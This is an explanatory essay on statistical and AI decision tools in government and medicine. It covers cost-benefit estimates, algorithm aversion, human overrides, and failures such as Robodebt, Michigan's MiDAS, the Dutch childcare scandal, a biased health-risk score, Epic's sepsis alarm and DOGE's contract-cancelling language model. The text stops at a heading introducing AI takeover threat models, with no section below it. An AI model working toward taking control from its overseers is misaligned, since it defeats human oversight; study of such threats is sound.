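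ΔW is what those people would be willing to pay for the policy's effects, ΔE is what the government spends up front, and ΔC is what it saves as a result. Suppose a programme costs £100 and is worth £150 to the people it helps. If it saves the government £40 later, its net cost is £60 and the ratio of benefit to net cost is 2.5. If it saves £99, the ratio is 150. Once the savings exceed £100, the programme saves the government money overall, and economists call the ratio infinite as long as people benefit. An infinite ratio doesn't show how large the gain is, because a programme with net savings of £1 gets the same ratio as one with net savings of £1 billion.

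All four models had an infinite ratio. The most detailed calculation is for bail in New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated a fall of about 40 per cent in jailing, and Ludwig and colleagues assumed that judges who only see the model's advice would achieve a quarter of that fall. With 20,000 hearings a year, half of which would otherwise end in jail, 1,000 fewer people would be jailed each year.

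The average stay on Rikers Island, the city's main jail, is 115 days and costs about $1,500 a day. Because a jail with one fewer prisoner still needs its guards and buildings, the researchers counted only a fifth of that cost as a saving, or $34,500 a person and $34.5 million a year. They valued each defendant's freedom and extra earnings at $3,200. News reports put the cost of building the tool at $2.7 million. The researchers raised this to $4 million and assumed, very cautiously, that the city would have to rebuild it every year.

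The result holds even if these figures are far off. At $34,500 a person, the city breaks even if the tool keeps 116 people a year out of jail. The saving per prisoner is the most doubtful figure, since the researchers note that staffing hardly changed as the Rikers population fell. But if the tool keeps 1,000 people out of jail, the city breaks even at a saving of only $35 a day for each, and the calculation assumed $300.

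| Decision | Present method | Saving to government | Cost of the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in New York City | Judges with an older risk score | $34.5 million a year | About $4 million | Simulation, with some figures from a working tool |
| Which workplaces to inspect for safety | Count of recent injuries | $209 million in extra tax | Probably under $10 million | Estimate from past records |
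| Which Medicare patients to test for a heart attack | Doctors | $4.8 billion a year | At most hundreds of millions | Estimate from past records |
| Which students need remedial courses | Score on one test | $230 a student | $140 a student | Randomised trial |

As the table shows, safety inspectors and colleges already used simple rules, and New York had given its judges a risk score since 2003. On recent data, that old score recommended release for 31.7 per cent of Black defendants and 41.1 per cent of white ones, while its replacement recommended release for about 84 per cent of both. In these three cases, the gain comes at least partly from replacing a crude model with a better one. That is still a form of under-use, but the remedy is to update old formulas, which is less controversial than handing a person's decision to a machine.

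The medical figure also combines the effects of using the model to rank patients by risk and requiring more health benefit from each test before paying for it. Together, these changes would mean 17,640 fewer stress tests and 11,908 fewer catheterisations a month among Medicare patients. Some of that reduction would come from the stricter standard, which is a choice about how much to spend on health, rather than from the model's predictions.

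Only the college result comes from a trial that applied the model's decisions to real students. The model used a wider set of academic records than the placement test, and it placed more students in college-level courses (13.6 percentage points more in English and 2.6 in mathematics) without lowering the pass rate. Students saved an average of $150 each. This case almost fully meets the standard for under-use because the trial measured both the students' results and the costs.

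The other three are good candidates for a trial. Ludwig and colleagues write that their numbers mean researchers should develop and test many more such programmes, but not necessarily that governments should expand these ones. They also say it would be premature to conclude that models are better value than other policies on average. They chose the four examples themselves, and 19 of the 130 policies in a standard library of such calculations also have infinite ratios.

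Costs beyond the software, and people's reactions to it, could change the answer. One of the designers of a tool that recommends contraceptives to women in Cameroon warns, in a World Bank blog post on the paper, that consulting everyone involved and running pilots can easily cost more than collecting the data and building the algorithm. Even a perfect tool achieves nothing if nurses or judges ignore it. People might also change their behavior in response. Prosecutors who see more defendants going home, for instance, might start to bring heavier charges. A $4 million tool that suits New York would make little sense for a small suburb unless many suburbs could share it.

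### Why people turn a good model down

People sometimes hesitate to use models even when they are worth using. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found one reason through five experiments. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each of several real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model used the same facts to predict the same outcomes.

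The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers. Another saw the model's predictions and the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for every prediction within five percentiles of the right answer.

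People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it over their own judgment, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own. Later experiments changed the pay, offered a stranger's predictions in place of the participant's own, or used a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Most participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better (610 of 741), yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Among those who saw it do better, the effect is clear in three of the four experiments where it could be measured.

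Confidence ratings suggest the reason is that people forgave a machine's errors less readily than a person's. Watching the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four of those experiments, while watching a person make larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one. Participants who hadn't seen the model's results generally had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster, so people didn't start out disliking machines.

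This helps to explain an apparently opposite finding. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Six experiments showed this, with tasks that included guesses about a picture, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts followed the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

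Some evidence also suggests that the public minds automated decisions less than lawyers and officials assume. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a survey-based study in a law journal, reports that people often preferred to have an algorithm decide, especially when it offered them some benefit, and that they cared more about what they stood to gain or lose than about accuracy. They also tended to stay with whichever option was the default. If so, some under-use may occur because nobody has changed the default.

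Still, people resist models more when the task is subjective or emotional, when the decision is high-risk and has an ethical side, and when they can't understand the model, according to research reviewed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Bail and medical care fit that description much better than guessing the popularity of songs.

One remedy is to give people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to their first paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. This is an easy way to get a model into use, but it also lets people make the predictions worse, so a designer has to keep the changes small.

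### Double standards, lawsuits and professional pride

The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods thinks the problem goes well beyond laboratory choices. Woods, in *Robophobia* (2022), describes five ways in which people treat machines more strictly than they treat each other:

- They expect near-perfect results from a machine, when the useful question is whether it does better than the present method.
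- They demand a full explanation of its reasoning, although American judges regularly issue orders with no explanation at all.
- They punish its mistakes more. In a survey of judges, the judges assigned more responsibility and awarded higher damages when a self-driving car caused an accident than when a human driver did exactly the same thing.
- They trust it less beforehand and second-guess it more afterwards.
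- They insist on keeping a person involved even where this makes decisions no better.

Woods's examples vary in strength. He points out that after Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental hiring tool at Amazon favoured men, none of the critical articles he cites showed that the tool was worse than the recruiters it would have replaced. That is a fair complaint about the coverage, but nobody showed that the tool was better either, so it isn't an example of under-use. Woods also grants that one bad algorithm applied to millions of cases does more damage than one bad official. This seems to justify stricter testing of a machine before anyone uses it, but it doesn't justify judging the machine against perfection.

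Organisations also have a legal reason to avoid models. Woods cites a 2011 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a systematic discrimination claim against Wal-Mart, partly because the company had left decisions to individual managers and had no company-wide method of evaluation to challenge. An employer that adopts a single formula creates such a method, and its bias can be measured. An employer can therefore be legally safer relying on managers' unrecorded hunches, even if they are more biased than the formula.

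Lawyers remain reluctant to rely on technology-assisted review even though American judges accept it, so fear of the courts can't explain everything. The software sorts through documents to find those relevant to a lawsuit. Woods reports that it is faster, cheaper and more thorough than lawyers at much of this work, particularly with large collections of documents. Some lawyers expect the other side to demand far more detail about the software than it would about a team of junior lawyers, and some are afraid for their jobs.

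Professional autonomy is also a factor. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, so the researchers suggested that people are especially averse to models that might replace them. Using a model usually requires those people's cooperation, though their resistance is a mistake only if they make worse decisions than the model does.

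### What people do with a score

Most organisations that adopt a model for serious decisions let a person overrule it, so the benefit depends on when that person does so.

Virginia gave its judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for serious crimes. The state explicitly meant the scores to reduce the prison population, according to the talk summary in Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). But *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reports that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less as time went on.

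The judges departed from the scores in a systematic way that suggests they had other goals, so this may not be under-use. In particular, they were lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Youth predicts further crime, but many people think it makes an offender less to blame. A judge who gives a risky 19-year-old a short sentence may be predicting badly or making a defensible moral choice, and we can't tell which from the outcome figures.

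Bail is a cleaner test because the judge has fewer legitimate goals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved in the same cases. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. This is good evidence of harmful overrides, but it also suggests that a ban would lose the skill of the few judges who know when to make an exception. A court could tell the two groups apart by keeping the record of exceptions that Meehl proposed.

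Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar result in hiring. Their paper *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

Other overrides have done good. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a model to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. The model alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and staff's judgment cut this to 9 per cent. In a related study, staff were less likely to follow a score when the computer had miscalculated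 it. But in Kentucky, overrides increased a racial disparity, because judges rejected recommendations for lenient bail terms more often when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white.

Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions round. They built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different past years. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73 per cent of applicants. Admissions officers saw only one of the two scores, chosen at random, so some applicants got the more favourable score by luck.

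The luck of having the higher score shown made little difference to admission. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, it raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A modest influence remains possible, because the margin of error allows an effect of about one percentage point and only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted.

The result is reassuring for applicants, who wouldn't want a university place to depend on which of two equally good models the office installed. But every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show whether officers weighed the scores sensibly or hardly looked at them. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, but that would have happened anyway, because the models predicted the university's own past decisions. The experiment also can't show that officers used the scores too little,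 because a model that imitates admissions officers gives no independent evidence that they should follow it.

### Trusting too little and trusting too much

Algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias, are both hard to measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the American public rejected an algorithm's correct advice 45.1 per cent of the time on easy problems where they could see the right answer themselves. People at the US military academy at West Point did so 44.4 per cent of the time. The study counts every such rejection as aversion, but some of these people may have made a mistake without having any feelings about the algorithm.

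Whether people trust a model too little or too much seems to depend largely on what they see of its errors. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, people often assume that algorithms perform almost perfectly but lose trust in them quickly after a mistake. So a clerk who never learns which flags were wrong will probably trust the model too much, while one who hears about every wrongly accused claimant but none of the false claims the model caught will probably trust it too little. Both would judge better if the office told them how often the flags were right overall and how their own decisions compared.

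The number of warnings also matters. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways a judge's willingness to follow a score could change over time. It could rise as the judge sees scores in a larger share of cases, fall as the number of high-risk warnings outgrows what the judge can act on, and fall as the judge sees more errors. Similarly, even a few false alarms about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can make hospital staff stop responding.

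In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave one judge a risk score only in even-numbered cases and found little overall effect. Raji and Liu think that a judge who sees scores in only half of all cases may ignore them to treat everyone alike, but might use them if every case had one. A trial that finds little effect may therefore underestimate the effect of scoring every case, though it could also overestimate it if the full system produced more warnings than the judge could handle.

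Automation bias is more likely where checking has become mechanical. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. A rule that a person must approve every decision does not by itself prevent this. Algorithm aversion seems most likely among experienced professionals who have their own opinion on the case and have seen the model fail. It sometimes arises because an earlier system served people badly.

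### How many organisations use them?

Adoption varies widely between fields. Lee and colleagues cite industry surveys in which roughly half of university admissions offices were already using AI tools by 2023. Woods cites a 2021 survey in which 31.1 per cent of lawyers used technology-assisted review in all or most of their cases. He also mentions a 2009 survey in which the great majority of clinical psychologists preferred their own judgment to a formula, 55 years after Meehl's book. By contrast, every courtroom in New York City was using the city's bail tool in early 2024.

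A low figure doesn't prove under-use, because document-review software helps most with large numbers of documents, and a lawyer whose cases are small may be right to do without it. Under-use is also possible where the figure is high, since an office can own a tool that its staff ignore or use only for something trivial. The admissions surveys count AI tools of any kind, so they don't show how many offices use one to help choose students.

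To measure under-use from such figures, we would need to know how many of the remaining offices would do better with a tested model. For most decisions nobody knows, because there are few tests. Raji and Liu cite a 2022 review that found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning in all of health care.

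## What harm has automating routine decisions done?

Organisations often adopt automated systems without first testing whether they leave people better off. The most thoroughly investigated example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The government wanted to identify welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings and recover the overpayments. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots, according to the overview by the royal commission into the scheme, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

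### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

The system worked in four steps:

1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared to the welfare department.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
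4. If the average for any fortnight was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and demanded it back, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, $13,000 in all. The student then stops work, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares no earnings for them. If the employer reports the whole year as the period of work, the system spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights and treats the student as having failed to declare $500 in every fortnight on benefits.

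Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that support arrived when income stopped. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay. According to an expert report to the royal commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, Australia had changed its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. People who took that work had the irregular income that averaging got wrong.

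The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 past mismatches with as little staff time as possible. Its planners seem to have assumed that all these files contained overpayments that could be recovered. The commission pointed out that a mismatch need not mean an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably found most of the overpaid money already.

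The new system also made recipients prove that they owed nothing. They had to account for earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses, and the pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Anyone who did not respond got a debt based on averaging. Some people who logged on and confirmed the yearly total also got one, because nobody had warned them how the system would use it.

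Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. Other counts are higher. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000 victims, and Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, count some 648,000 members of the class action. The class action also included people who had received a notice but whose debts didn't depend on income averaging. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according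 to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

Redress has been slow. The government cancelled the averaged debts and returned the money, and a 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, though almost a third of the class got none of it. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid a false debt, or an individual assessment with up to A$50,000 for damage to health. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Repayment and compensation total A$2.4 billion, according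 to TRT World, whereas the government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

Officials hid the legal problem, so it is harder to say how much of the harm came from automation. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while preparing that proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal trial. Those officials could have misled colleagues about a paper-based scheme too. Automation let the department apply the unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people without the officers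 who used to check each file and might have noticed false debts.

### Appeals that didn't stop the error

Robodebt's victims could appeal, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department went on averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise important points of law, so that one successful appeal can help others. It also recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation, and giving independent experts access to the rules.

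Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013, its unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in benefit claims. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out the claimants' account of the system. When an employer reported earnings for a whole quarter, MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with fortnights. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many of the messages went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

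The agency later reviewed its own findings. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that MiDAS alone had found fraud in 40,195 cases and was wrong in 85 per cent of them. Staff had some part in the finding in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Involving staff clearly wasn't enough to prevent false findings, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped.

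Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million that October, nine years after it had accused some of them of fraud.

A multiple-choice form also restricts what people can say in their own defence. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a home care assessment that asked about foot problems. The assessor recorded that one amputee had none because the foot was missing. A human reviewer would see at once that this answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software had no field to record the amputation.

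The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance for childcare and reclaimed it if their paperwork was incomplete. Under its all-or-nothing reading of the law, a parent who couldn't document a small part of their own contribution might have to return a whole year's allowance, often thousands of euros. Even the courts gave parents little help, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until 2019. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) found that officials, lawmakers and judges had all contributed to the harm.

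From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model trained on past cases to help choose whom to investigate. The model scored applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the officials weren't told why an application had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax office.

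*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) counts 30,000 parents wrongly accused of fraud in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and treats it as a failure to let people contest decisions. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cleared many of their debts, and by 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents. The model selected whose papers an official would examine, but people had written and enforced the rule under which parents could owe ruinous debts over a missing receipt.

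### A million claims

Fraud detection would produce many false accusations even with a sound rule and honest officials. Suppose a government checks 1,000,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent, and its system flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. The system would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones.

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
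| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

About 85 per cent of the flagged claims are honest. If fraud has base rate b, and the system flags a share t of the fraudulent claims and a share f of the honest ones, then the share of flags that are right is:

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Even if the system caught all 10,000 fraudulent claims, it would still wrongly flag 49,500 honest ones. For half the flags to be right, the error rate on honest claims would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. If only one claim in 1,000 were fraudulent, just 900 of 50,850 flags would be right. A lower fraud rate is the more realistic change to the example, because the Robodebt commission heard evidence that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule.

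Suppose an investigator looks at every flagged claim, clears 90 per cent of the honest ones and mistakenly clears 10 per cent of the fraudulent ones. The result is 8,100 correct accusations and 4,950 false ones. The government has to pay for 58,500 investigations and still needs an appeals process for people wrongly accused. Stopping payment at the first flag, as the imaginary benefits office did, would save the money spent on investigations but leave 49,500 honest households without their benefits.

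MiDAS was also wrong about 85 per cent of the time, but the match with this example is a coincidence. Its errors came largely from bad rules and from treating people who didn't reply as guilty, and accounting for base rates would not have fixed either problem.

### Sick patients who cost less

American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, such as more nurse visits and easier appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

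Sicker patients usually cost more, but at the same level of illness Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The model therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. Patients who scored in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for the programme, though not all joined. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of automatic candidates from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The model didn't use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so checking only the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed the bias.

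The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. When the team retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The fault therefore lay mainly in the choice of proxy, and correcting it did not require abandoning the model. However, the figures come from past records, and nobody has counted how many patients missed out on care or how many hospitals changed their scores. Unlike the benefit claimants, these patients had no letter to appeal against, and most probably never knew the score existed.

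### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Another medical model failed when hospitals used it far from where it was built. In 2017 the health records company Epic released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis. Wang and colleagues describe how hundreds of American hospitals adopted it over the next five years. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a random patient who gets sepsis above a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

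Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm level studied, it flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model caught 843 cases, but doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of them.

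Epic had built the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Patients and clinical practices were different elsewhere, and they also changed within a single hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that Michigan switched the tool off in April 2020 because the arrival of Covid patients set off too many false alarms.

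A changed population explains only part of the gap. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) found that the tool ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when scored on predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the study counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection. Much of the tool's apparent skill therefore came from picking up signs that a doctor was already worried.

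Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after the 2021 study and a series of news reports. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), the company changed its definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the known faults, but each hospital still has to test whether the retrained version gives useful warnings. No study has established how many patients the original version harmed.

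### The argument against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues think that failures like these come from the method itself, which they call predictive optimization. An organisation uses machine learning to predict what a person will do or experience, then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers bail scores, but not welfare rules written by officials or software trained to mark essays as human examiners marked past ones.

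The approach is attractive because the alternatives have obvious faults. Written rules tend to be crude, and lobbying can shape them. Human judgment is inconsistent and costly. A model promises a clear goal and the most accurate way to reach it. To see whether it keeps that promise, the researchers went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones that were still in use. These covered bail, child maltreatment, hiring, school dropout, credit, suicide, medical risk and life insurance. They looked for seven shortcomings in each:

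- **Prediction and action come apart.** A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring won't change that. The decision can also alter the outcome, since a higher bail amount can make reoffending more likely.
- **The target is a stand-in.** Bail models predict arrests, because nobody can observe all crime, and police arrest some groups more readily than others.
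- **The people change.** One bail tool was built on 1.5 million cases, but in some places that use it violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Courts there jail too many people.
- **Lives are hard to predict.** A simple formula with two facts about a defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137.
- **Groups get different error rates.** Better data can't remove the whole difference.
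- **Proper appeals cost money.** Explaining a complex model and reviewing its mistakes uses up the savings that justified it.
- **People adapt to the score.** An American proposal to give kidneys to those who would gain the most years of life was rejected partly because patients might have benefited from letting their kidneys fail sooner.

When two groups reoffend at different rates, a model whose flags are equally reliable for both can still wrongly flag a larger share of one group. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and 500 would reoffend in the first and 300 in the second. In both, the model flags 60 per cent of those who would reoffend, and 60 per cent of its flags are right. In the first group it flags 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, so 40 per cent of the 500 who would not reoffend are flagged. In the second it flags 180 correctly and 120 wrongly, so only 17 per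 cent of the 700 who would not reoffend are flagged. Equalising these rates would make flags less reliable in one group than in the other, or catch a smaller share of one group's reoffenders. A human judge who sorted people equally well would face the same choice, but it would be harder to see.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". They allow that some may be justified, but want the organisation to show in advance that its system overcomes the seven objections, because until now campaigners and journalists have had to prove harm afterwards. They would set a lower standard where little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who wants a holiday, and a higher one where the state imposes a burden that people can't avoid.

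They also suggest alternatives, including simpler models, written priority categories and partial lotteries. A university could set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it, openly admitting that nobody can predict which of them will do best. The researchers concede that a lottery would be a poor way to set bail. Written categories also have a weakness, because well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

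Wang and colleagues assessed eight systems for seven shortcomings and found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations. In 34 of them, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, such as a finding about a similar system. They attribute much of this to companies' secrecy, which is plausible but doesn't make the evidence stronger. The eight systems also weren't a random sample, and showing that a system has a fault doesn't show that people would be better off without it.

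The objection that applies most widely is that predicting an outcome doesn't settle what to do about it. Kleinberg and other economists had argued that some policy choices are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast of rain is enough. Wang and colleagues say they have never found a real problem of this kind. Bail in New York comes close, because the law told judges to consider one prediction, but a court could also help defendants turn up instead of jailing those who might not. A forecast alone isn't enough to tell which works better. The randomised trial of college placement described earlier answers this objection for one model, because it measured how students fared after the model's decisions.

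### Which failures were the models' fault?

Defenders of statistical models reply that some of the worst failures involved crude rules and no statistical model, that people also make mistakes and leave fewer records of them, and that organisations have fixed some faults once somebody measured them. Each reply applies to only some of the five cases.

| Case | Was a statistical model at fault? | Had people done better? | Did finding the fault lead to a fix? |
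|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, it averaged by a fixed rule | Yes, officers used to seek proper pay records | Only after years of warnings |
| MiDAS | Mainly fixed rules | Somewhat, but still wrong in 44% of cases | After about two years |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Partly, in choosing whom to check | No, officials and judges enforced the harsh rule | Only after a political scandal |
| Health-risk score | Yes | Not measured here | Yes, in a test on past records |
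| Epic's sepsis tool | Yes | Often, doctors had already treated most of the cases it caught | Partly, with a new version |

The first reply is right about Robodebt. Fitting a formula to past cases and testing it on new ones would probably have shown at once that averaging failed for casual workers. Wang and colleagues leave hand-written welfare rules out of their argument for a similar reason. But the reply defends only the models. Anyone who worries about automated decisions in general can still cite Robodebt, because a better formula with the same uninformative letters and ineffective appeals would also have left innocent people in debt.

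Human error is a weaker defence of automation in these cases than in the bail studies. Robodebt replaced a slower method that looked for real evidence. The health-risk score better supports the argument that algorithms are easier to audit than people. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare every patient's score with the medical records, trace the bias to one design choice and test an alternative on the same data. Nobody could test the judgments of a thousand nurses that way. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* offers a good answer to the common remark that humans are black boxes too. Decisions about benefits and loans have rarely depended on one person's private judgment. Institutions require written reasons, checks and appeals because people are unreliable, so a model that replaces these procedures should come with the same protections.

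Measurement helped most where the organisation had a reason to act on the results. Hospitals want to find sick patients, and Epic wanted to keep its customers. The Australian government, however, had budgeted for the money Robodebt would bring in, and kept the scheme going despite years of tribunal rulings and legal warnings.

### A language model reads the contracts

Newer AI can make these mistakes with documents that older systems couldn't process. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, used a language model to decide which US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to mark as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025) obtained the code and its results and reported on them in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*.

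The program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and instructed it to judge whether the work directly supported patient care. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. It also valued more than 1,000 at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The reporters identified at least two dozen marked contracts that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. They couldn't establish how many cancellations the tool caused. Its programmer told them that mistakes had been made and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output.

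Like Robodebt, the program applied one badly designed procedure to every file. It also produced false figures, whereas Robodebt started from income that employers had actually reported. A clerk could have found the error in a minute by opening one of the $35,000 contracts, but only if someone had assigned that check before the cancellation went out.

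## Were fears of takeover premature, and are they now?

The critics' first premise is that takeover is impossible or very far off. In the 2010s they defended it by pointing to things AI programs couldn't do, so we can check whether the systems of late 2026 can do them.

### The technical case in 2017

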